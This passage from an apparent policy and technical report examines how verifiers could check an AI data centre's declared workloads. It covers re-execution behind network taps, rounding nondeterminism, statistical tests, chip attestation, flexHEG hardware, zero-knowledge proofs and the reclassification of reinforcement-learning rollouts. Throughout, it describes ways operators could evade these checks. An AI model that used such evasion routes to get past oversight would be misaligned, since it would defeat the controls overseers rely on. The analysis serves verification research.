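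Running a large model takes fast chips, which are too complex for anyone to rule out tampering. Cankaya therefore divides the work within each set. A small, simple computer sends the inputs, but not the output the operator recorded, to a fast machine and then compares the two outputs itself. A compromised fast machine could not fake a match, because it would not have the recorded output. A result leaves the room only if every set produces the same one, and if nothing is wrong, it may only confirm the fingerprints the verifier asked about.

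The kind of job determines how closely the taps can follow the work. For inference, a few hundred chips can form a self-contained group, so the taps only have to handle requests, answers and files. A training run like job A needs all 10,000 chips to exchange data constantly, so the verifier would have to treat the whole site as one group or tap internal links that carry far more traffic. If the site split into small groups on 18 June and the operator secretly continued training across them, the data passing between groups would cross the taps, and the manifest would have to account for it.

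### How a false entry shows

A false entry can come to light in three ways:

- The operator cannot produce the traffic behind a fingerprint. It has then failed the check, whatever its explanation.
- The operator produces data that give a different fingerprint. This also counts as failure, because the data are not what crossed the cable.
- The data are genuine, but running the declared model on the declared input gives a different output. The operator may have used another model or misstated the technical details, or something may have malfunctioned.

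Only the third case needs interpretation because, as Cankaya points out, the parties cannot tell from a failed match alone whether the cause was cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The system deters nobody if they explain away every mismatch, and the agreement will not last if they treat each one as a breach. He wants them to measure typical faults before the system goes into service and to agree on how to investigate the rest. If the sets of computers in the closed room produce different results, no result leaves the room, and the parties investigate that too. They also need to limit how many such failures they allow, because a machine rigged to cheat could cause one to leak a single bit of information.

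For job B, the operator might declare the traffic from its hidden training as answers to customers. The genuine traffic would contain no such answers, and forged answers would not match the fingerprints. The operator would be safer serving a few real customers and training with the remaining capacity. Every request in the manifest would then pass because it took place. The verifier would have to add up the work and notice that 10,000 chips had answered far too few requests.

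### Why honest repeats differ

Two honest runs of the same job can give slightly different numbers because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 65,504, the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. But if the chip first adds −65,504 and 1, it rounds the exact result, −65,503, to −65,504 because the format cannot represent −65,503. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

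A chip adds up thousands of products for every number it calculates, in an order that depends on its design and software, and the order can affect the result. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two Nvidia GPUs and got 0 on an L40S and 0.002 on an A100. The order can also change on a single machine, because a server processes many customers' requests together and the software may divide the arithmetic differently for a batch of 5 than for a batch of 40.

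Most of the resulting differences are tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them for programs that turn a text into a list of numbers. Changing the batch size shifted those numbers by at most about 10^-7 with 32-bit arithmetic and 10^-4 with 16-bit arithmetic. With one kind of 8-bit arithmetic, the shift reached 0.03. In a language model, even a tiny shift can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and the text then continues differently. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always chose the most likely word, and still produced 80 different answers.

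A verifier that demanded identical outputs would often fail honest operators, but one that accepted any output that looked about right could let a dishonest operator, for example, serve a cheaper model or hide messages in the choice of words.

### Fixing the order, and what it costs

One solution is to make every machine add in the same order. According to Cankaya's summary, a system called *Verde* does this with 32-bit numbers and produces identical results on several types of Nvidia GPU. But 32-bit arithmetic is slower than 16-bit, and chips are fast partly because their software can choose the order that suits each batch.

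Critics of re-execution therefore object that it would slow down the whole fleet to check a tiny sample. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote software that gives the same result for any batch size, but it reduced throughput by about 20%. At the invented site, that would be like losing 2,000 chips, which would have cost $80 million at the H100's price of about $40,000. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from similar software for its V4 model. This is DeepSeek's own account, but it suggests that the 20% loss reflects early software more than an unavoidable slowdown from requiring exact results.

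Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, replies that the operator doesn't need to slow down. He ran models repeatedly with unmodified software and got bit-identical results whenever the conditions were the same. The operator only has to record those conditions: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model is divided among the chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while a service is running, and logging it takes one whole number per step.

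The exceptions were a few models with weights compressed to whole numbers. Some of the software for these models lets parallel calculations add to the same total in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. One compressed model became repeatable when Cankaya switched software.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. For the most complex part of a model with 4 billion parameters, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers he compared. Badash and colleagues independently reproduced matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a model's arithmetic, for three generations of Nvidia GPU and three number formats.

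If a job can be repeated exactly, rounding errors can help reveal undeclared work. Adding undeclared requests to a batch would often change the last digits of the results for the declared requests, so a repeat with only the declared requests would not match. In Cankaya's tests, however, batch size stopped affecting the numbers when the model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and he cites an average prompt length of 5,400. For prompts that long, the evidence would have to come mainly from the stage where the model writes its answers. A verifier might prefer that the operator not use software that gives the same result for any batch size, because it would remove this evidence.

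Neither Cankaya nor Badash and colleagues have reproduced a whole training step. The backward pass often uses software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Repeatable alternatives exist, and DeepSeek uses them because they make errors easier to track down. Exact repetition therefore seems achievable for job A, but nobody has demonstrated it at close to that size.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the trainer logs how it rounded, and an auditor follows the log while training the model again. If their results differ, they compare fingerprints of the weights at the halfway point, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on until they find the step where the difference began. For a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons are enough. Badash and colleagues object that the rounding log takes up a lot of storage.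 The auditor also has to repeat the whole run, so the method suits a dispute over one model better than routine checks on a large site.

### Tests that allow for small differences

If the operator can't or won't record the exact conditions, a verifier can use statistical tests instead. These tests apply to inference and check whether the answers came from the declared version of the model. For example, an operator that declares job B's model in its full 16-bit form could serve customers a version compressed to 4 bits, which needs less memory and runs faster, and use the freed chips for something else.

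*TOPLOC* records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer for later comparison. According to Karvonen and colleagues, its single acceptance limit for all models is too loose to detect compression. They also point out that such records don't prove the model wrote the text, because an operator could take a text from anywhere, run it through the declared model and record matching numbers.

*DiFR* avoids this by testing the choice of words. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the program adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the verifier use the same seed for the random numbers, they should pick the same token, and in the experiments they did so more than 98% of the time. When they differ, the verifier measures how far the total for the operator's token is below the total for its own. The gap is small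 if the operator is honest, but sometimes large if the tokens came from another model. The verifier can process the finished text in one pass, which is usually three to five times as fast as generating it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They measured success by the area under the curve, which is 1 if the test separates honest from dishonest batches of tokens perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than guessing. They counted only settings that wrongly flagged at most 1% of honest batches. Compression to 4 bits gave an area above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Compressing only the model's working memory of the conversation, a subtler change, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

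The results were worse when the honest runs came from different types of chip. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the test could no longer reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of word choice. Using the same hardware and software as the operator solved the problem. A second version of *DiFR* compares condensed records of the model's internal numbers and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression, but like *TOPLOC*, it can't prove that the model wrote the text.

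A tolerance always leaves the operator some freedom, and Cankaya thinks statistical tests can limit but not eliminate what an operator hides within it. That limit is probably good enough for checking whether a company is serving a cheaper model than it declares. Exact repeats are worth the extra record-keeping when states suspect each other of smuggling data out through the answers.

### How many samples are enough

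If a share f of the record is false, one random sample misses the false part with probability 1 − f. The chance that k independent samples all miss it is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − f)^k.

June's record covers 7.2 million chip-hours, and the false job B accounts for 42% of them. Six samples would have about a 96% chance of finding it (1 − 0.58^6). If only 1% of the record were false, the verifier would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of finding a false entry, and if 0.1% were false, it would need 2,995. One per cent of June's computation is about 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models, so a few hundred good checks could catch false entries that hide even a fairly small training run.

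The formula doesn't include the size of the site, and Cankaya stresses that the work of checking does not grow with the amount of computing, which is true for detecting a given share. But at a site ten times as large, 1% of the month's computation would be 10^24 FLOP, and finding a false 10^23 FLOP would again take about ten times as many samples. Under a treaty that limits absolute amounts of computation, sampling would have to increase as data centres grow.

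Repeating inference takes little compute at these numbers. Cankaya calculates that repeating 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token like the one in job B, would take 3.8×10^18 FLOP. One of the site's chips could do this in under three hours. If 0.1% of the requests were false, the repeats would have a 96% chance of catching at least one. He estimates that three ordinary processors could do the arithmetic alone in a day, but that it would take at least ten times as many to also imitate the GPUs' rounding.

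The formula assumes that the operator can't predict or influence which samples are chosen, and that each sample represents the same amount of computation. If the amounts varied, the operator could hide a lot of false work in a few entries. The 42% figure also assumes that checking any chip-hour of job B would expose the false label.

The checks must also produce few misses and few false alarms. If a repeat exposes a false entry only half the time, the verifier needs 598 samples instead of 299 for a 95% chance of detecting that 1% of the record is false. If a test wrongly flags 1% of honest samples, an entirely honest operator has a 95% chance of failing at least one of 299 checks, the same as the chance of catching an operator that falsified 1% of its record. *DiFR*'s 1% limit on false alarms is therefore too high for a single pass, and a verifier would have to retest flagged answers with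 many more tokens. Exact repeats avoid false alarms caused by rounding.

Finally, the samples come only from work in the record. If they pass the check, that limits how much of the declared work could be false, but it doesn't show how much work is missing from the record.

### What has been built

The programs for repeating work are further along than the equipment for capturing evidence.

| Part | State |
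|---|---|
| Weight snapshots and trusted cluster (Shavit) | design |
| Checks on training transcripts (Jia and colleagues) | working code; forgeries have passed |
| Statistical tests of inference (Karvonen and colleagues) | working code, tested on models of up to 30 billion parameters |
| Exact repeats of inference (Cankaya) | working prototype for one model with 4 billion parameters |
| Exact repeats of matrix multiplication (Badash and colleagues) | working code |
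| Network taps that calculate fingerprints (Cankaya) | design; ordinary taps are on sale |
| Closed room with rival computers (Cankaya) | design |

Stock exchanges and defence agencies already use taps that copy network traffic. Cankaya considers fast hashing in simple circuits a mostly solved problem, though he knows of no product that does it. The system also needs a filter that removes hidden messages from the traffic, but the best one so far runs on a programmable switch, which a rival state is unlikely to trust. It is also unclear whether splitters can copy traffic from the fastest links in a data centre without disturbing those links.

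Cankaya wants the verifier to be able to recalculate almost all outgoing traffic from the incoming traffic. But data centres also send logs, software updates and administrators' commands, and nobody has published how much of the total these make up. If much of the traffic can't be recalculated, the operator could hide results in it.

The closed room has a precedent in arms control, where researchers built devices that measure a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only whether it passed. Those devices perform one fixed calculation on a small amount of data, but the room in Cankaya's design would have to run current AI models using a company's weights and its customers' messages. He accepts that even a few leaked bits could do damage.

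For training, the gap between theory and practice is even wider. The transcript checks work on small models and honest operators, but none has been tested on a run the size of job A, with 10,000 chips and an owner that has a reason to cheat. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, who want to replace re-execution with cryptographic proofs, overlook these checks when they write that no technical means of verifying training exists.

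## Certificates issued by the chip and cryptographic proofs

Rerunning part of a job takes a second set of computers and a room that both sides accept. A verifier would need neither if the chip signed a statement about what it ran, though the statement would be only as trustworthy as the chip. Alternatively, the operator could supply a mathematical proof that an output came from the declared model. The verifier would not have to trust the chip, but producing the proof takes far more computing than the job itself.

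### What a chip signs

Attestation relies on a pair of keys. The chip signs with a private key that stays inside it, and the verifier uses a public key, received beforehand, to check whether a signature came from that chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the manufacturer fuses the underlying keys into Nvidia's H100 at the factory.

A check has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a random number, so that the operator cannot reuse an old report.
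2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
3. The chip's security module takes fingerprints of the firmware and the loaded program, adds the random number and signs the result.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of known versions.

The verifier then knows that a genuine chip started a known program on approved firmware. For job B, that program might be a standard AI library. Such a library can both train and serve models, so the certificate would be genuine even though the declaration of "inference" was false.

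A certificate can also cover code and data loaded later. *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees describes software from two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that signs both. An auditor with the complete logs could see that job B's chips had loaded training code. But someone would have to read and understand the operator's code, and the signature would still not show how many operations the chips performed or what the customer wanted the answers for.

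The operator can also run other software without requesting a certificate. If the verifier receives valid certificates from only 2,000 of 10,000 chips, it can't tell from them what the other 8,000 ran, so it needs certificates that account for every chip and every hour.

### Confidential computing on current GPUs

The commercial form of this technology is confidential computing. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The H100 has one, along with circuits that encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor. Cloud customers use these environments to keep their models secret from the provider.

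A workload declaration reverses this arrangement, because the suspect may own the chip. The certificates are fairly reliable evidence against a cloud customer, but less reliable against an operator that owns the site and can open the servers.

Scale is another limit. In April 2025, Nvidia's version was in early access and worked only within a single server. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still called the lack of multi-GPU support the central weakness, but it relied on earlier sources and noted that Nvidia had announced such support for its next generation. Job A would require protecting 10,000 chips while they constantly exchange data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of its computing power.

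*Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison, 2025) presents EQTY Lab's certificates as tamper-proof. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and the certificates can be no more secure than the chips they rely on. Researchers have published physical attacks on trusted hardware, and as of April 2025 Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne think such certificates may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them, but probably not against a state with unrestricted access to the machines.

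### What each level of checking needs from the chip

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three levels of claims that a chip could support.

Compute accounting requires the least from the chip, which needs a meter (such as a clock-cycle counter), a protected place to read it and a key to sign the readings. The signed readings would expose an operator that declared 4×10^24 FLOP for job A when the chips had performed 6×10^24. They wouldn't expose job B, because its declared FLOP count is correct.

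Classifying workloads also requires readings that distinguish training from other work, and a program to interpret them. Network switches could provide some of these readings, such as how many chips exchange data and in what pattern. The classifiers tested on telemetry rely on the operator being unable to fake the readings, which signed measurements would guarantee.

Detailed workload verification covers the model and the data. The operator might prove that it avoided a prohibited data set, or that it ran a required safety test, without showing the verifier the data or the weights. This requires confidential computing across the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues point out that only some of the chips in a large training run handle the input data, so certificates from the other chips contain no information about that data.

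### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

In Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design, a small separate computer called the guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules, so the design doesn't rely on the chip to report on itself. The processor can then sign a certificate that the work complied, without revealing the details. Authorised parties could update the rules, for instance if a set number of governments signed the new version.

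In the strongest version, all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor can read. The chip's inner workings then matter less. The network card seems the most promising place for an interlock that outsiders could add to existing servers. Amazon already replaces the network cards in some Nvidia systems with its own.

A sealed enclosure protects both processors. For checking past work, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because an inspector can see that someone has opened it. A promise about future work needs an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it, since an operator that no longer minded being caught could otherwise break the seal and carry on. Either kind has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and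 that the cost of doing so per chip is hard to estimate. That cost matters at the invented site, where hiding job B would mean opening thousands of enclosures.

### Checking a declared compute graph

A guarantee processor could check a much more detailed declaration than the table for June, such as a compute graph, which lists each mathematical operation and data transfer that led to a result. The operator can submit the graph in advance or declare each operation as the chip performs it. Advance declaration doesn't work for a mixture-of-experts model, because the route each token takes depends on the token.

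The guarantee processor reads blocks of the AI chip's memory and recalculates random parts of the declared results. Petrie and Aarne want it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to repeat roughly half a per cent of the work. Authenticated encryption on the links between chips would confirm the transfers.

If the operator trained during job B, an accurate graph would contain backward passes and weight updates. A false graph with only forward passes would show unchanged weights, but the weights in memory would have changed, and the random checks would find the difference. This assumes that the guarantee processor reads the real contents of memory. A network card has to read memory through other components that an attacker might control, and the paper leaves open how hard it would be to falsify a whole graph that way.

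Storage is manageable if each chip keeps its own part of the graph. At Petrie and Aarne's rough figure of 10 kilobytes per second per chip, job A would produce about 15 gigabytes on each chip and 150 terabytes in all. Checking a rule about the whole run would require summarising those parts across 10,000 guarantee processors.

### Counting FLOP across many chips

Petrie and Aarne have a simpler method for counting operations that doesn't need a complete graph. Each chip restarts with empty memory, a new session number and a counter at zero. Whenever the chip sends data, its interlock attaches a list of every session that could have influenced the data, with the number of FLOP each had performed. The receiving interlock merges this list with its own and keeps the higher figure for each session.

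Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, its 2,000 is already on the list, so the total stays at 3,000. At about 28 bytes per entry, a list for all 10,000 chips would be less than 0.3 megabytes.

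This count follows results from chip to chip, so it could expose job B, which a meter on each chip could not. If the site served customers in separate groups of 100 chips, the count for an answer leaving on 30 June would be the 6×10^24 FLOP that went into the model plus at most 4.4×10^22 from the answer's own group. If the whole site had instead gone on training, the count for the final weights would be the full 1.04×10^25 FLOP.

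The main way to evade the count is to disguise results from other work as outside data. Petrie and Aarne propose having an auditor confirm where large data sets came from, or holding outside data back for a set time. A three-month delay would slow an operator that kept restarting from its own earlier results, but customers' requests can't wait that long. The system could admit small amounts of unexplained data as long as it logged them.

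The count can also be too low. It follows only data that one chip sends to another, so it may miss discarded attempts at generating training data. Those attempts count toward the total under the European Commission's guidelines, so even a perfectly secure counter could give a lower figure than the one the law requires.

### What exists and what needs new silicon

| Part | State | Time estimate |
|---|---|---|
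| Signed reports on identity and firmware | on sale, for example in the H100 | none needed |
| Counters for operations and memory traffic | in the H100, but designed for debugging | none given for securing them |
| Guarantee processor that measures power | prototype | none given |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | established methods, not yet adapted to AI chips | 1–3 years |
| Guarantee processor in a network card | design | 2–4 years to deployment if integration is easy |
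| Compute-graph declaration and its checks | design | about 24 person-years |
| Secure meter or guarantee processor built into the AI chip | needs new silicon | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier |

Petrie and Aarne, who made most of these estimates, think a project costing $10–100 million could build a version that fits existing servers. Their figures for its parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. The range of 3.7 to 7.9 years is the sum of 1 to 4 years to change the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a similar estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to spread.

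Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed flexHEG and secure on-chip metering as plausible mechanisms without working prototypes, so the 2027 date now looks unrealistic.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular model, run on a particular input, produces a particular output. The operator commits to the weights, then runs the model and generates the proof. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret, so the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

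Cryptographic proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose the operator claims that multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B, gives C. The standard method of multiplying them takes n³ multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random list of numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes 3n². For n = 10,000, that is 3×10^8 multiplications instead of 10^12, and a false C would almost certainly fail the check. Recent systems extend the idea to whole models with a technique called sumcheck, and use commitments so that the verifier never has to see the matrices.

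Checking a proof takes much less time than producing it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that the proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) produced a proof for a toy language model on a laptop. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested three sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, on an ordinary processor. For a model with 32 billion parameters, *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token.

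| Parameters | Extent of the proof | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | toy model, laptop | 14 seconds | *Jolt Atlas* |
| 124 million | 16 tokens, ordinary processor | 104 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| 774 million | 16 tokens, ordinary processor | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| 7 billion | one pass, zkLLM | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
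| 13 billion | one pass, zkLLM | 803 seconds, plus 986 for the commitment | Karvonen and colleagues |
| 32 billion | 1,000 tokens, weights not hidden | about 15–25 seconds, calculated from the rate | *Sable* |

Within one system, proving time rises with model size, but newer systems are so much faster that the largest model in the table has one of the shortest times. *Sable* reports a proving time 40 to 64 times shorter than zkLLM's. Part of the difference comes from a faster GPU, and Sable also does less, because it doesn't hide the model's weights. *Sable* cites another system, FlashProve, that does hide them and takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token on an H100.

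Older estimates can therefore be misleading. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues repeated a calculation that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. The calculation multiplies the 803 seconds by 2,000, as if each token needed its own proof, but the rate that *Sable* gives for zkLLM implies that the 803 seconds already covered about 2,000 tokens.

Proving everything would still be far too slow. At 40% utilisation, one of the invented site's chips needs about 0.005 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for inference, so FlashProve's proof takes about 110 times as long as the work. If job B really were inference, proving all of it would occupy the whole site for almost four years. But a verifier needs only samples. Proving 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each would take one chip about 12 days, or 100 chips about three hours. (FlashProve's rate comes from texts of 1,024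 tokens, and longer ones would cost somewhat more.)

Checking only a sample of a model's calculations can reduce the computation needed further. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only selected layers, and its method has been run on a model with 70 billion parameters, though only once. In the faster protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover commits to all the intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the numbers along one path through the network. The verifier checks them in about 12 milliseconds, but it sees some of the weights and learns nothing about the calculations off that path.

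Proofs of training are much less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it does not prove a complete training run. Its reported times are sums of separately measured operations on synthetic values, for one 512-token text at a time. If proving training had the same overhead as FlashProve has for inference, the site would need more than five years to prove all of job A.

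Even if computing were cheaper, the proofs would show only that the declared model gives the recorded answer, not which chips did the work, when, or what else those chips were doing. Like re-execution, they would therefore miss training run at a site that also served a few real customers. The proofs also cover arithmetic in a fixed form, and systems such as zkLLM approximate some of a model's functions, so the proven output can differ slightly from the one the customer received.

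Cankaya therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B". They might one day replace the closed room where rival computers repeat the work, but network taps would still have to record the traffic that the proofs account for.

### Whether rivals can share a chip

Petrie and Aarne don't expect a foreign government to trust a manufacturer's claims about the guarantee processor, so they propose publishing its design and letting outsiders scan randomly chosen chips for differences from it. They also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and, when the results disagree, accepting the one that two of the three share. The guarantee processor can be small and simple, so auditing it is more realistic than auditing a whole AI chip.

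Cankaya thinks researchers should give very low priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. He points to an experiment in which researchers hid a flaw in a chip by changing only the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The flaw added no parts, left the layout unchanged and was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nobody can patch such flaws once the chips are in use. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust and, by his account, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

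These are strong arguments against relying on scans. They are weaker against three processors that check each other, since an attacker would have to corrupt two of them in compatible ways. Cankaya's design is similar: each side trusts only its own computers, and a result is accepted only when the computers agree. But he needs such computers only at the taps and in one room, whereas flexHEG puts them beside AI chips throughout the site. A corrupted guarantee processor there could also harm the operator by leaking secrets or sabotaging the work.

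Cankaya also wants equipment that governments could install within weeks or months, which rules out waiting for new chips. The tradeoff is that his system's taps can reveal a violation but, unlike flexHEG, can't stop a chip from working.

His design still depends on trust outside the electronics. In the online discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objects that the two sides need at least a trusted way of tracking chips, because a government could build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agrees the problem is important but leaves it out of scope, and expects the solution to be more political than technical.

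*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that, for treaties, hardware should reveal tampering, as nuclear seals do, but need not prevent it. That standard is easier for an enclosure to meet, but it doesn't answer Cankaya's objection to shared chips, because a flaw built in at the factory doesn't break the seal.

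## Checking declared purpose and risk category

A job's purpose depends on what people do with the result, sometimes weeks after the chips have finished. Suppose the assistant in job B answers a question about contract law. The operator may be serving a customer, collecting examples to train its next model, or training the current model by scoring its answers. The weights, code and arithmetic can be the same in all three cases. One answer can also serve two purposes. If the operator sends it to a customer and later trains on a copy, the entry "answering customers' requests" becomes incomplete.

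### Real inference with a second use

Suppose job B really was inference, but only half of it served customers. For the other half, the operator wrote its own prompts and saved the answers to train a new model. That half comes to 2.2×10^24 FLOP, or about 11 trillion tokens including the prompts. The checks on amount, kind and model would find nothing wrong:

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
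| Operation count | no discrepancy | the declared amount is correct |
| Telemetry and power draw | no discrepancy | the chips ran only inference |
| Weight snapshots | no discrepancy | the weights never changed |
| Re-execution or cryptographic proof | no discrepancy | the declared model does produce the recorded answers |
| Certificates from the chips | no discrepancy | the chips loaded inference code |

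Correcting the false purpose would still change a disclosure that uses Lifland's categories. External inference would fall from 42% of June's computing to 21%, and AI R&D would rise from 58% to 79%. The computation used to produce these private data would also count towards the new model's total. If the model trained for 23 days in July, using 8×10^24 FLOP, adding the computation for June's data would bring that total to 1.02×10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold.

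To find the second use, a verifier can first check where the answers went. For each request the verifier picks at random, the operator would have to produce the customer's account, the invoice and the traffic that carried the answer out of the site. If half the requests had no customer, a random sample of five would have a 97% chance of including at least one such request. The operator might invent customers, for example a subsidiary that buys answers and hands them back, so the verifier also needs to know who owns and pays for the accounts. Searching for the stored answers would be less useful, because 11 trillion tokens of text take up only about 44 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

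The new model's training data are a second source of evidence. If the operator has committed to both June's traffic and July's training data, software in a closed environment can search the training data for text from the traffic. Exact copies are easy to find, but if the operator has rephrased the answers, the software has to look for similar text, which is slower and less certain. However, an operator that conceals the origin of a data set of trillions of tokens has to document a false one. The United Nations brief lists the origin of training data among the things that can be verified now or soon.

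A lineage record would connect the two models by listing each model's starting weights, its training data, and any other models that produced that data. One of Cankaya's example treaty rules would require developers to commit to every checkpoint and its training data, during and after training. Under such a rule, the operator would have to name June's model as a source or leave a gap that the verifier could ask about. If the answers had gone to real customers as well as into the training data, those customers' accounts and invoices would be in order, and only the training data and the lineage record could reveal the answers' use in training.

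### Reinforcement learning blurs the boundary

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks whose answers can be scored automatically. It writes several answers, called rollouts, for each task. A program scores them, an update makes the better ones more likely, and the updated model writes the next batch. Most of the work is therefore inference, although the whole process is training.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of about the same size as the invented site. About 10,500 GPUs produced more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks. The run used 3.9 to 5.4 inference GPUs for each GPU that trained the model. A classifier watching individual chips would have correctly labelled about four in five as inference.

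Most other recent measurements are of time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) collect earlier figures and add their own in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports the costs of training two Cantonese-language models, and *SortedRL* (2026) proposes a faster way to schedule rollouts.

| Source | Measured as share of | Share spent on generation |
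|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | GPUs | about 80–84% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 8 billion parameters | time per training step | 80.8% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 30 billion parameters | time per training step | 86.6% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, own runs | time per training step | 49%; 58% with longer reasoning |
| Earlier studies that they cite | time per training step | about 70%, 85% and over 90% |
| *SortedRL*, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | "computational resources" | 70% |

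The share of operations can be much smaller. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the computation into generating answers, updating the model and scoring. Leaving out scoring, and assuming the usual 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, generation makes up 25% of the FLOP if the developer trains once on every token, and 77% if it trains on only one answer in ten. Generation takes up a larger share of the time than of the operations because a chip writing token by token spends much of its time waiting for memory.

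Two honest operators could therefore report the same run differently, one as 80% inference by chip-hours and the other as 25% inference by FLOP. Any rule on how a company divides its computing between training and inference has to specify the unit. It also has to state that rollouts count as training, or a company could report most of its reinforcement learning as inference without falsifying any measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that regulation may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference, and that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

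For now, rollouts still differ from serving customers in ways a verifier could look for. The clearest difference is that the weights keep changing. In Reflection AI's run, the machines generating answers paused repeatedly to fetch new weights from the machines training the model. A service for customers can keep the same weights for weeks. For job B's model, at two bytes per parameter, each fetch would bring about 200 gigabytes into a group of chips, and network taps and weight snapshots could each reveal it. In rollouts, the model also answers the same task many times, and the software saves the probability of each token for use in the training update.

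An operator could put the training chips in another building and leave only inference at the declared site. The updated weights would then have to enter over the tapped connection and would no longer match the fingerprint of job A's model. But if job B only produces data for a separate model, its weights stay fixed, so neither sign would appear.

A verifier would also have to require operators to keep the rollouts. According to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), developers typically discard them after the corresponding update. The paper treats the rollouts as a second representation, besides the weights, of what the model learned. If that is right, another model could learn from stored rollouts, which could make them valuable enough to need declaring separately.

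### Internal and external use

An employee and a paying customer can send the same question to the same model. A verifier can tell them apart from account records, invoices and the destination of the answer, but not from the model's output. This evidence is fairly good for ordinary commercial traffic, because companies need to record who owes them money. It is weaker where the customer is a business partner or a subsidiary. Heim and colleagues also warn against letting an AI company with its own data centre avoid rules for cloud customers by calling its use internal or not listing itself as a customer.

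The verifier can settle some cases without checking who made the request, by comparing the fingerprint of the weights in use with a list of approved models. Cankaya calls this check unambiguous and deterministic. If a rule forbids all use of a new model for 60 days, any job that loads its weights during that time breaks the rule. Compressing a model changes its fingerprint, so the list needs an entry for every version. Once the company may sell access to the model but not yet use it for its own research, the fingerprint can't distinguish permitted use from forbidden use, and the verifier has to go back to account records.

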